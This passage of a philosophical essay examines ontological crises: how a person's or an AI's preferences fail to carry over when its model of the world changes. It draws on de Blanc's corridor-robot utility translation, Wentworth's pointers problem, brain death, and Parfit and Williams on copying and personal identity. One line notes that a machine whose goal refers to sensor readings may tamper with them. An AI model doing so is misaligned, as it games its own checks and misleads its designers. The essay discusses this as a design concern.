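4. The agent therefore has no defined preferences over the new states.

The conclusion is a little too strong. If every reasonable translation ranks two new states the same way, the agent still has a preference between them, much as an incomplete ranking still ranks two options when all its utility functions agree. The argument shows only that preferences have gaps where the translations disagree, so the extent of the gaps depends on how often they disagree.

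### A robot in a corridor

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a machine that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It models the world with classical physics, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, so it is not obvious which states meet the goal. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal by the machine's sensor readings, which do not change with the theory. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the region itself, and a machine whose goal refers only to readings may tamper with them.

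His solution is to translate the goal automatically, and he tests it on a robot in a corridor. The robot believes the corridor has four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. He wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. It should match the states exactly if the models have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same.

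To find such a map, he adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones and chooses the pair that makes this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the results of action *x* in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ give what the robot sees in each state. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are identical. For the first term, the robot translates its new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The term is small if the result is close to the new model's own prediction. The third term makes the same comparison in the other direction, and the second and fourth compare what the robot expects to see.

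De Blanc's program searched from random starting points and found several different solutions. The table shows the best result from ten runs. The third column gives the scores for his goal, and the last gives the scores for a robot whose goal is to be as far right as possible, with the four old locations scored 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New location | Matching old location | Goal: stand at the right end | Goal: as far right as possible |
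|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

De Blanc's robot goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The old and new models match less well in the middle. Moving right from the third location takes the robot to the fourth, but translating through the old model gives this only a 36% chance, with a 50% chance of reaching the fifth location and a 14% chance of staying at the third.

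De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. In an online discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why he had chosen this measure of distance, and another thought the search for such algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature".

### Several reasonable translations

The last column of the table shows why the choice of method matters. The old robot valued every step to the right equally, but de Blanc's scores make the first step worth 1 and the second worth 0.5. Evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 would keep the steps equal and the locations in the same order, but they would lead to different choices under risk. With de Blanc's scores, the robot prefers the second location, worth 1, to a coin toss between the first and third, worth 0.75 on average. With evenly spaced scores,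 it is indifferent between the two options.

Colthurst (2013) raises a similar objection using a line that turns out to have 100 positions instead of ten. If each new position takes the score of the old one that contains it, the robot gains nothing from most steps and a whole point from a single step. A reader answered that de Blanc's map uses probabilities, which can smooth out such jumps. Colthurst proposes choosing among the possible utility functions using "meta-preferences", which are preferences about what a utility function should be like, such as smooth or simple. He stresses that designers have to supply them. If he is right, the old preferences and the new model are not enough to determine the translation.

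But Colthurst also thinks that the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how to translate the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. This makes the third premise less plausible for many changes in science. Even so, relativity can still leave a goal without an obvious translation.

The blog post *Ontological Crises* (Bayesian Investor, 2018) imagines a programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms and builds an AI that gives moral weight only to people who exist now. He dies before he can correct it, and people later settle distant galaxies. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. Two instances of the AI could therefore differ by centuries over when a distant settler starts to have moral weight, without disagreeing about any fact. The Earth's rotation alone could give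 the same settler moral weight at one hour and not at another.

The post considers six ways in which the AI might resolve this:

- It could define "now" by its own motion.
- It could adopt one standard of time for everyone.
- It could count only people whose births it could in principle have observed.
- It could count everyone whose birth it can no longer influence.
- It could conclude that it does not matter when a person is born.
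- It could guess what the programmer would have chosen if he had given up his view.

The first option stays closest to what the programmer meant by "now", while the others give more weight to his reasons. The blogger finds all six somewhat counterintuitive but does not claim that any is wrong. The programmer may never have had a view that would decide between them.

### Crises in people

In 2012, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects loose change around a house and whose model of the world contains only everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal applies to coins and not to particles. Dai argued that people face a similar problem.

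Dai thinks people's everyday models also treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic. In these models, pain is something like a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. People avoid a crisis by keeping their old models and using physics only for particular tasks, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai doubted that this would still work in a future of copied and merged minds, and took seriously the possibility that no principled translation from everyday models into physics exists.

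Loss of religious faith may seem a common example of an ontological crisis, since a believer's aims can depend on a God she no longer believes in. Dai did not consider it severe, because a world of people and matter is much the same with or without God. One reader objected that someone who derives every duty from God's will is left with none. Dai doubted that anyone really has such values, whatever they profess. He thought that pleasing God is usually one aim among many, so people who lose their faith can still pursue the others.

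If Dai is right, former believers are poor evidence that people can cope with a deeper change. They still have the concepts of self and other people, which would be in doubt in a city of copied and merged minds.

### Death after the ventilator

For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and consciousness all stopped for good within minutes of each other, so nobody had to decide which of these mattered most. Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after her brain had permanently stopped.

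In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare patients in an irreversible coma dead. It argued that these patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that outdated criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Both arguments were practical, and neither relied on a new finding about death. In 1981, a model law for the American states accepted either of two criteria for death: the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain.

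Many defenders of the brain criterion held that it captured what people had always meant by death, because a body without a working brain is no longer an integrated organism. In 1998, the neurologist Alan Shewmon weakened this argument by collecting cases in which patients' bodies had kept functioning for weeks, and occasionally for years, after brain death. The dispute also has practical effects. In 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious exemption, and her heart kept beating until 2018.

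Suppose a man in 1940 asked his doctors to do everything they could for as long as he was alive. His words do not settle what they should do if a ventilator later keeps his heart beating after his brain has permanently stopped. If he cared about life only because he wanted to be conscious, he had a defined preference but expressed it badly. If he had never had a reason to separate consciousness from a heartbeat, he may have had no preference about this case.

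### Words that do not cover new cases

Philosophers had already described this weakness of ordinary words. Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, trace the idea to a 1945 symposium on verifiability, where the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say if the cat next door grew gigantic or came back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word "cat" do not cover such an animal because nobody had it in mind. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*.

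In *The "Open Texture" of Empirical Concepts and Linguistic Anti-Reductionism of Friedrich Waismann*, Ogleznev describes open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and adds that people can remove vagueness but not open texture. Even if the planners of the example city agree on how to count copies, their rule might fail to cover two residents who merge their minds every night and separate every morning.

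In 1982, the philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders who had never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in flight, they call it a bird. If they first find one crashed in the jungle with people living in it, they call it a house. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have.

People might classify copies in a similar way. The woman may think of copies as people if a survey introduces them as new neighbours, and as equipment if it begins with the machines that run them. She already has firm views about how to treat people and equipment, so either way she may feel that she is reporting a view she has always held.

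Some preferences are hard to apply even after she accepts that copies are people. One of Dai's readers asked how someone who wants every person's views to count equally should treat a resident who makes many copies of himself. Giving each copy a vote follows the rule that everyone gets one, but it lets one man outvote his neighbors. The woman may have supported the rule both because it gave everyone a vote and because it kept one person from outvoting the rest, without ever having to choose between those reasons.

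### Criteria that come apart at the extremes

This can happen even when people agree on how to classify everything. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander suggests that people learn what happiness is from examples, such as an unhappy prisoner and a happy millionaire. These examples fit more than one idea of happiness, so one person may come to judge it by quality of life and another by positive emotions. In ordinary cases they will rarely notice the difference.

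Alexander thinks morality works the same way, and that moral systems give similar answers in ordinary cases because people built them to fit the same cases. Their answers diverge in extreme cases. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure might want to convert all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue experiencing euphoria, which almost everyone else would find appalling.

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, the blogger Alexey Guzey objects that meaning and positive emotion already conflict in ordinary lives, because the most meaningful lives involve a constant struggle against adversity. If so, people have some practice weighing the two, and their views may be more settled than Alexander suggests. But this objection applies only to considerations that people have had to trade off before.

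The woman's two ways of valuing worlds differ only on choices that affect digital minds, so they have hardly ever conflicted in her life. Years of consistent decisions about family, work and politics would therefore not show which one she holds, or whether she has settled on one. In a city where most residents are digital minds, the choice between the two matters more than almost anything else.

### Finding what a preference is about

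The AI system that proposes the city may describe it in categories that the people it consults don't have. To act on their preferences, it must work out which things in its own model those preferences are about. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world high. If a few pictures of other worlds show mass graves on the news, he ranks those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that he wants killings kept out of the news.

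He wants people to be safe, whether or not he ever hears about them. Wentworth argues that most human values are about latent variables, the statistical term for things people infer but do not observe directly. Some of these things may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but perhaps no state of the world would satisfy her.

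An AI that relies on a person's model may therefore make bad predictions, but a better model may not include the things she cares about. The happiness of digital minds could be one of those things. If the city's digital residents feel nothing, a wish for them to be happy is much like the wish about ghosts. If they have states that are only partly like human feelings, the AI has to decide which of those states, if any, the woman's word "happy" covers.

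### What survives a change of model

Many people are unimpressed by the argument because their preferences have already survived large changes in theory. One of Dai's readers said that learning apples are made of atoms had not made it any harder to eat them. On this view, people care about structures such as apples, warmth and friends, which any accurate theory has to account for.

Another reader argued more generally that a new theory of physics does not make a preference undefined. A person's brain turns the world into a picture of the world, then turns that picture into a judgement. If the two steps count as one process, its input is the world itself, whatever the true physics may be, and a new theory just describes that input better. Dai replied that such a process would have to work for every possible state of the world, and he could not see what process that might be.

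The defence works well for discoveries about what familiar things consist of, because the apple is still there and people respond to it as before. It works less well when the world itself contains something new. The woman's brain would produce some judgement about nightly mergers of minds, but Wilson's islanders also had a ready answer about the aeroplane, and their answer depended on how they first came across the plane.

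The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a rule he calls "rescuing the utility function". By default, a new theory about what things are made of should not change what a person values. She should look for whatever in the new theory best fills the role of the thing she cared about. For instance, someone who believed heat was a fluid and liked warm rooms should still like them after learning that heat is the motion of molecules. The rule seems sensible, and it is a good answer to anyone who concludes that pain doesn't matter because it doesn't appear in physics. But it gives no way to choose when an old concept has more than one possible successor, as the concept of death did after the ventilator was invented.

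Wentworth offers some reason to expect a single successor in many cases. He thinks an alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could still recognise the pattern people call a tree, because examining one tree reveals a lot about others. Some evidence suggests that AI systems converge in this way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as image models and language models improve, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. However, agreement between the two kinds of model reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether this was strong.

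In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions under which concepts are sure to carry over between two agents that make the same predictions using different internal models. Roughly, a concept must account for everything that the parts of a thing reveal about one another, and an observer must be able to tell from separate parts whether it applies. Before the ventilator, "dead" came close to meeting the second condition, because a stopped heart and a permanent loss of consciousness each meant that the other was present or would soon follow. Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after she had permanently lost consciousness, two observers could agree on every prediction about her and still disagree about whether she was dead.

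Copying would break a similar connection in the example city. In an ordinary town, the number of bodies equals the number of minds and, among adults, roughly the number of voters, so any accurate model will contain something that matches "one person". In the city, forty copies might share one childhood and run on a single machine. A model could predict everything the copies do and still allow several ways of counting them.

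## Wanting to survive when people can be copied

If there are forty copies of one man, his neighbours have to decide how to count them, and he has to decide which copies' lives he should care about as his own. A resident of the example city could face a similar question, since she could move from her body to a computer or wake up as two people. Wanting to survive doesn't tell her what to choose until she knows which of the resulting people, if any, would be her. So self-interest may not carry over to the city intact, even though it looks like the preference most likely to, since almost everyone wants to be alive in the future and to do well there.

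### One operation, two descriptions

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, described one imaginary operation in two ways and found that they supported opposite fears. In the first version, Ann and Bob enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. Afterward, the person in Ann's old body has Bob's character and seems to remember Bob's life, and the person in Bob's old body has Ann's character and seems to remember hers. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that he will later give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks Ann and Bob to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get which treatment.

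Suppose Ann asks for the money to go to Bob's old body, and the experimenter tortures the person in it instead. That person remembers making the request and protests that she asked for the opposite. Now suppose Ann asks for the money to go to her own old body, and the experimenter agrees. The person in Bob's old body remembers making that choice and regrets it. Both cases suggest that Ann has moved to Bob's body and should want the money to go there.

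In the second version, a man tells Ann that he will torture her tomorrow. He adds that by then she will have forgotten his warning and everything else she now remembers. She will instead have false memories that match a living person's life, because they will come from that person's brain. Williams thought none of this should calm her, since a person can lose her mind and still feel pain. Yet everything the man describes also happens to Ann's body in the first version.

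The second description might be misleading because it leaves out Bob, who ends up with Ann's memories. To find out whether he matters, Williams set out six operations, each followed by the torture of the person in Ann's body:

1. Ann loses all her memories.
2. She loses her memories, and her character changes.
3. Her character changes, and she acquires invented memories.
4. Her new character and memories fit a real person, Bob.
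5. They also come from Bob's brain, by a method that leaves Bob as he was.
6. The same happens to Ann, and Bob receives her character and memories.

Ann plainly has reason to fear the pain in the first case. If she has no reason to fear it in the sixth, that reason must disappear at some case after the first, but it is hard to say which. She could have moved to Bob's body only at the last step, and that step changes nothing in her own body. If the person in her old body is not Ann in the sixth case, the exactly similar person in the fifth is not Ann either. Ann would then have ceased to exist by the fifth operation, and perhaps earlier.

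This resembles a framing effect, but with ordinary framing people can often say which of their two answers they stand by. Williams had both descriptions and still did not know which option it would be wise to take. Under Kahneman's informal test, that reaction suggests there might be no underlying preference. In the end, Williams tentatively suggested that Ann should send the pain to Bob's old body, though he called this choice risky. His reason was that the principle that she can fear future pain, whatever changes come before it, seemed more straightforward than the idea of changing bodies.

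*Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021) discusses Williams's observation that imagining the operation from the outside supports the view that people go where their memories go, while imagining it from the inside supports the view that they stay with their bodies. A survey about the example city might therefore get different answers if it asked what would happen to "you" rather than to "a resident".

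### Scanned, copied and divided

The best-known cases of copying come from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a scanner on Earth that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars uses the record to build an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner and thinks the journey has gone well.

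In the branch-line case, a newer scanner does not destroy the original body. The traveller steps out on Earth and can talk to his replica on Mars. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his family, but most people would probably find this a poor substitute for living. Yet the replica is the same as in the first case. Anyone who would happily use the first scanner has to explain why a few extra days of life on Earth make the outcome so much worse.

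In the division case, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and either half can sustain his memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, he would seem to have survived. When both succeed, he can't be identical to both patients, because they are two different people, and there is no good reason to pick one of them. Parfit concluded that the man is neither, but that this is nothing like ordinary death, since the second transplant's success doesn't make the first a failure. He argued that people should care about psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits, rather than identity. According to Bioethics Today's *Head Transplants, Personal Identity, and Derek Parfit*, he thought such a continuation would be "as good as" survival.

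### Philosophers disagree

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take it in late 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions, including one about a teletransporter that uses new matter. Each person also received ten of 60 additional questions at random, and could answer more. One of the 60 was about mind uploading, which the survey described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

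| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Respondents who thought people survive one of these procedures also tended to think they survive the other (a correlation of 0.65). Metaphysicians and epistemologists were more likely than other philosophers to reply, and so were men. But when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialism and gender, the results for both questions changed by less than two percentage points.

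The answers also look fairly stable. In comparable departments, 36.2% of philosophers thought people survive teletransport in 2009 and 36.0% thought so in 2020, while the share who called it death rose from 31.1% to 34.3%. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant effect of asking the teletransporter question before or after a general question about personal identity, although order strongly affected answers to questions about runaway trolleys. Many philosophers therefore seem to have settled beliefs about survival. But a follower of Parfit might answer "death" and still step into the machine without regret, so these answers are little evidence of what the respondents would want.

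### Two ways of thinking about oneself

People without philosophical training seem to move between the two views. *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, describes experiments that Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno published in 2010. When asked what a future person would need to be the same person as the participant, over 70% mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality. Over 80% rejected the claim that the future person would need none of the participant's memories.

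Nichols and Bruno then adapted the second of the two descriptions of Ann's operation. They told participants to imagine surgery that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain". This conflicts with the earlier answers, though the sentence may have encouraged agreement by calling the patient "you". Nichols and Bruno gave more weight to the psychological answers, which participants mostly kept even when they considered a concrete case that suggested the opposite.

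Tierney and colleagues also report experiments that changed people's beliefs about themselves. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had some participants read that a person's core identity changes radically around graduation, and others that it stays much the same. Those who read about change were more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, as if the later reward would go partly to somebody else. Tierney and colleagues used the same method with 132 people who imagined needing a root canal in a week or a year, and found that reading about change had no detectable effect on their anxiety.

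Tierney and colleagues conclude that people think of the self as a collection of traits when considering money or punishment, but think of it differently when considering pain. The root canal evidence is weak, because a year of ordinary change is far milder than losing every memory, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. But if the conclusion is right, a person's wish to survive could rest on two standards that rarely conflict in ordinary life.

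Copying also challenges the ordinary idea of a person. In the studies in *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018), participants consistently judged that one person existed in two places at once. *Putting your money where your self is* reports experiments in which 1,525 people considered accidents that split a person in two, and divided compensation money or settled inheritance claims between the two successors. Most relied mainly on memory, personality and psychology, and gave some weight to the body and social relations. Many identified the original person with both successors. This violates the logic of identity if the successors are different people, because two things identical to a third must be identical to each other. The participants may have thought that one person was in both places, or they may have been using "the same person" loosely.

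### Who approves of uploading

*Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Kaj_Sotala, 2018) summarises four studies of moral attitudes to uploading by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, with 952 participants in total. People who valued purity and were more sensitive to sexual disgust condemned uploading more, as did older people. People familiar with science fiction were more accepting. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including personality and general values.

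*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a later paper from Laakasuo's group, surveyed 1,007 people about mind uploading. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife, and who also felt strongly that their lives mattered, were the least likely to approve of it. The paper cites earlier findings that people who fear death approve of it more.

These patterns suggest that people answer from attitudes they already have, so their approval is not arbitrary. But disgust and fear of death are reactions to the idea of uploading, and neither shows whether the uploaded person would be the same person who was scanned. Someone who fears death could have strong reason to welcome uploading if she would survive it and to dread it if she would not. People can also approve of the technology for others without wanting it for themselves.

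### One person with £100, or two with £180

Suppose the planners offer the woman a choice before she goes to sleep. Under option A, one person wakes with £100. Under option B, two copies wake, one with £140 and the other with £40. Both have all her memories, and copying has no other costs or benefits. She wants whatever is best for herself, and she can work out what that is in several ways:

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Better option |
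|---|---|---|---|
| Add up what her successors get | £100 | £180 | B |
| Take their average | £100 | £90 | A |
| Look at the worst-off | £100 | £40 | A |
| Follow the original, if that is the copy with £140 | £100 | £140 | B |
| Follow the original, if that is the copy with £40 | £100 | £40 | A |

Someone who cares only about the original can choose between two copies only if one has a better claim to be the original. If one wakes in her old body, she may choose that one. If machines build both from new matter, neither has a better claim, and she may place no value on option B.

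In ordinary life, each person has one successor, so the total, the average, the lowest amount and the original's share are always the same. A lifetime of prudent choices would therefore not show which rule a person follows. Asking the copies afterwards would not help either, as in the case of Ann and Bob. Both copies remember making the choice, but the one with £140 approves of it and the one with £40 does not.

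None of the rules is obviously right in other cases. If she adds up what the copies have, she must prefer a thousand copies with £1 each to one person with £100. If she averages, she must conclude that she would do better if the poorer copy never woke, even if that copy would have been glad to live. If she looks only at the worst-off copy, she must refuse any number of rich successors when one would be slightly poorer than she would have been alone.

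Her preference may still be defined for some offers. If the poorer copy received £110 instead of £40, every rule in the table would favour option B, although she might still refuse if she thinks copying would kill her. With the original amounts, wanting the best for herself doesn't determine which option she prefers until she has a rule.

### A hidden fact

One response is that the woman already has a definite preference and lacks only information. Survival would then depend on a fact beyond body and psychology, perhaps the location of a soul. In the PhilPapers survey, 14.9% of respondents accepted or leaned towards a view of this kind. Richard Swinburne defended such a view by imagining a surgeon who transplants the two halves of a patient's brain into separate bodies, then tortures one of the resulting people and makes the other rich. The patient can choose which body gets which treatment.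 Her choice still seems risky, because she could know everything about the surgery and not know which person she will be.

If this is right, option B is a gamble. At even odds it is worth £90 on average, so a woman who avoids risk would take the £100. But nothing supports even odds. Each copy would sincerely claim to be her, and examining their brains or memories could not show which one had the soul. Williams said his experiment would be easy to interpret if ghostly persons really moved between bodies, but he thought nobody could seriously use such a model. This response gives her a definite preference, but it can't guide her choice.

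### Indeterminate survival

Perhaps there is no fact about whether a copy would be me, because these are borderline cases of "me". Whether a revived club is the same club that closed years earlier may be a matter of how people choose to talk, and Parfit thought questions about personal identity could be empty in the same way.

Williams thought this might satisfy an onlooker but would be useless to Ann. Someone who knows that she or one of four other people will be hurt can be partly afraid, because the victim will turn out either to be her or not. If it is indeterminate whether the person in pain will be Ann, there will be no such outcome. She can't expect to half-feel the pain. She also can't imagine it as hers without assuming that she will feel it, and refusing to imagine it as hers seems to assume that she won't.

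He thought it even worse to say that people could decide the matter by convention. Lawyers may have to decide who owns a property after a confusing series of changes, and they can do so on whatever grounds seem reasonable. But Ann's fear for the person in her old body should not disappear just because others have found a reason to call someone else "Ann".

In "Decision-Making under Indeterminacy" (2014), J. Robert G. Williams argued that a rational person in such a case must arbitrarily choose one way of resolving the indeterminacy and act on it, and that this choice then constrains her later decisions. Suppose it is indeterminate which copy the woman will be. She may treat herself as the copy with £140 and choose option B, or treat herself as the copy with £40 and choose option A. Once she has chosen, she can't switch to the other copy whenever it suits her.

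His account also gives her a reason not to hedge. Suppose the planners let her give £140 to either copy and £40 to the other, or £85 to each. If she were cautious and thought that one copy was really her, but did not know which, she might choose the equal split. But if it is indeterminate which copy is her, the equal split is not best under either resolution, so she should give £140 to whichever copy she has settled on. Levi's rule for incomplete preferences excluded the compromise option for the same reason.

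The advice is consistent, but it is hard to accept when the outcome is torture. Ann would have to use something like a mental coin toss to decide whether to fear the pain, and she might be terrified whatever the result. The account may be a better guide to action than to feeling. It also explains why the woman's choice would not reveal an earlier preference, since she could rationally have chosen the other way.

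### Caring about continuity

If Parfit is right, the woman can stop asking which copy she will be. Both copies are fully continuous with her, so she has the same kind of reason to care about each. On this view, uploading that preserves her psychology is about as good as ordinary survival, and the traveller in the branch-line case has little reason to despair.

But psychological continuity only determines which people matter to her, not whether she should add the copies' shares, average them or protect the poorer copy. A parent with two children faces a similar problem but can treat it as a question of fairness between other people, whereas the woman is trying to find out what is best for herself.

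Ann's fear in the second description is also evidence against the theory, since all her psychological links to the person in pain are gone. Someone who shares that fear cares about something besides continuity. Parfit would say that this fear is a mistake, but she may still have the preference he is criticising.

Mark Johnston objected in the 1980s and 1990s that strange cases such as division should not overturn ordinary self-concern. Identity might matter in nearly every case, and concern for both resulting people might be a reasonable extension when identity breaks down. Parfit's later example of transplanting a head onto another body does not show which of them is right. Bioethics Today reports that Parfit believed most people would judge the patient to be the same person, but she keeps both her brain and her memories, whereas uploading keeps only the memories.

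### Choosing whom to count

If there is no hidden fact and the woman doesn't already accept a theory of what matters, she may have to choose a rule. She could decide to treat every copy as herself, or only the one in her old body, and plan her life accordingly. The decision would create the preference, as with the commitments Chang describes.

But she needs some basis for the decision, and self-interest can't provide one, because she is deciding whose interests count as hers. The copies may also reject her rule. If she adds up the shares and chooses option B because its total is higher, the higher total doesn't benefit the copy who gets £40. Where copying is common, people who readily count copies as themselves would tend to make more of them, so their view could become the majority view without anyone having found a good argument for it.

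She does not have to choose one rule for everything. The philosopher David Shoemaker, whose work Tierney and colleagues discuss, argues that different practical concerns depend on different relations between a person now and a person later. A woman who loses her memories and personality in an accident still owns her car and is still her husband's wife, although her friends may feel that they have lost her. In the same way, the copies might share responsibility for a crime committed before the copying, while only one of them keeps the house. A law could settle who owns the house, but the other copy would still remember it as hers.

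## Values that depend on death, scarcity and limits

Even if the woman settles who she would be in the example city, she still has to ask whether the things she cares about now would matter there. She admires courage, wants people to share fairly and takes pride in her work. Courage seems to need danger, fair sharing seems to need a shortage, and pride in work seems to need a job worth doing, but the planners hope to remove much of all three.

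Many objections to worlds like the city follow one pattern, the presupposition argument. A value has its point only under some limit, the new world removes the limit, and so the new world is worse. The conclusion does not follow, because removing a limit can affect a value in different ways:

- The value may not apply to the new world. Someone who values a good umbrella has no complaint about a country where it never rains.
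- The value may count against the new world. Someone who loves climbing has a real complaint about a country without hills.
- The value may take a new form. Someone who treasured her sister's letters may be just as happy with phone calls, because what she wanted was to hear from her sister.

If one of the woman's values doesn't apply to the city, she can compare the city with the present world only by her other values, and if none of those applies either, she has no preference. If a value counts against the city, she has a defined preference in at least that respect. If a value takes a new form there, her ranking depends on how much the new form is worth to her, which she may not know yet.

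A person can often tell whether she values a limit itself or only how people respond to it by asking whether she would bring the limit back if it were gone. People who admire firefighters do not want more fires, but a climber whose hills had been flattened might well want them back.

### Three centuries at the age of 42

Bernard Williams made the best-known argument about death in a 1973 essay, "The Makropulos Case". The essay discusses a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who took an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

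Williams thought death was usually a misfortune because it frustrates what he called categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. But he thought an endless life would use up these desires. For such a life to be worth wanting, the person living it must clearly be the one who wants it now, and the life must suit the aims she has now. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have had every experience that could mean something to her, and she will be bored. If her character keeps changing, she has to ask what the later lives have to do with her present aims.

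The two halves of this dilemma are different kinds of objection. The woman already wants to avoid misery, so boredom would give her a reason to reject an endless life, but this objection depends on the prediction that she would get bored. If her character changes instead, that may mean only that her present aims don't apply to the person she becomes, who might be content.

John Martin Fischer disputed the prediction in 1994. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that one can. But others can be repeated without end if a person spaces them out, as Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his reply. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add that some desires concern other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a dessert. A scientist who wants to understand the universe might also never run out of questions, an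 example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020).

Others have defended Williams. In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) answers the common objection that people may never run out of things to live for. A. G. Gorman accepts that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but holds that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims. In the PhilPapers survey, roughly 45% of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41% would not.

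The example city raises a milder question, because its planners have stopped ageing but not death. If one resident in a thousand died each year from accidents and other causes, residents would live about 1,000 years on average. They could also choose not to go on living, as Čapek's heroine did. So even if Williams is right about boredom, his argument gives the woman a reason to want the option of dying, but hardly a reason to want old age.

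### Deadlines and dangers

Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people's values take their shape from the knowledge that they will die. A life has stages, and people judge success partly by what suits each one. Health and safety matter as they do because people can lose them for good. Because time is short, people must decide what is worth doing with it.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, *death afterlife justice and value*, Scheffler said that there is no reason to think the same things would matter to us if we were immortal, and that we have little or no idea what would. This sounds like a claim that our values do not apply to immortal lives. But in *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he gives reasons against immortality, arguing that it would undermine our confidence in the value of our activities and that we need to die ourselves while other people live on.

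The two claims are compatible if they concern different people. Someone who became immortal might lose the values she has now and gain others that nobody today can imagine. She could reasonably regret the loss, but she could not say whether the exchange was bad. If Scheffler is right that we know little about what immortals would value, we can't be confident that their lives would be worse than ours.

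His point about time is also less decisive than it looks, because death is not the only thing that makes time scarce. An ageless mother can learn the violin in any century, but her daughter is seven for only one year. She also cannot attend two weddings at the same time. If she could copy herself, she could attend both, so copying may change the value of time more than a longer life would.

In *Mortal Immortals*, a chapter first published in the 1980s, Nussbaum (2009) discusses the Greek gods, whose lives lack much of what people admire in human lives. A god who can't die can't risk her life for a friend. But in a passage quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, Nussbaum says courage requires only a risk of death "or of serious damage". Residents of the city could still drown, lose a limb or lose a friend, so they could still be brave. Nussbaum later gave up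 much of the argument that human values depend on death.

In a world without danger, no one would have occasion to be brave. Whether that is a loss depends on why people admire courage. A woman who admires her grandfather for what he did in a war can be glad that her son will never have to do the same, because she values courage only where there is danger. Someone who thinks that people become shallow without danger would object to a world without it. In "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910), the philosopher William James proposed conscripting young people for hard and sometimes dangerous labour, so that they would acquire a soldier's virtues, including courage, without fighting anyone.

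### Fair shares when there is enough for everyone

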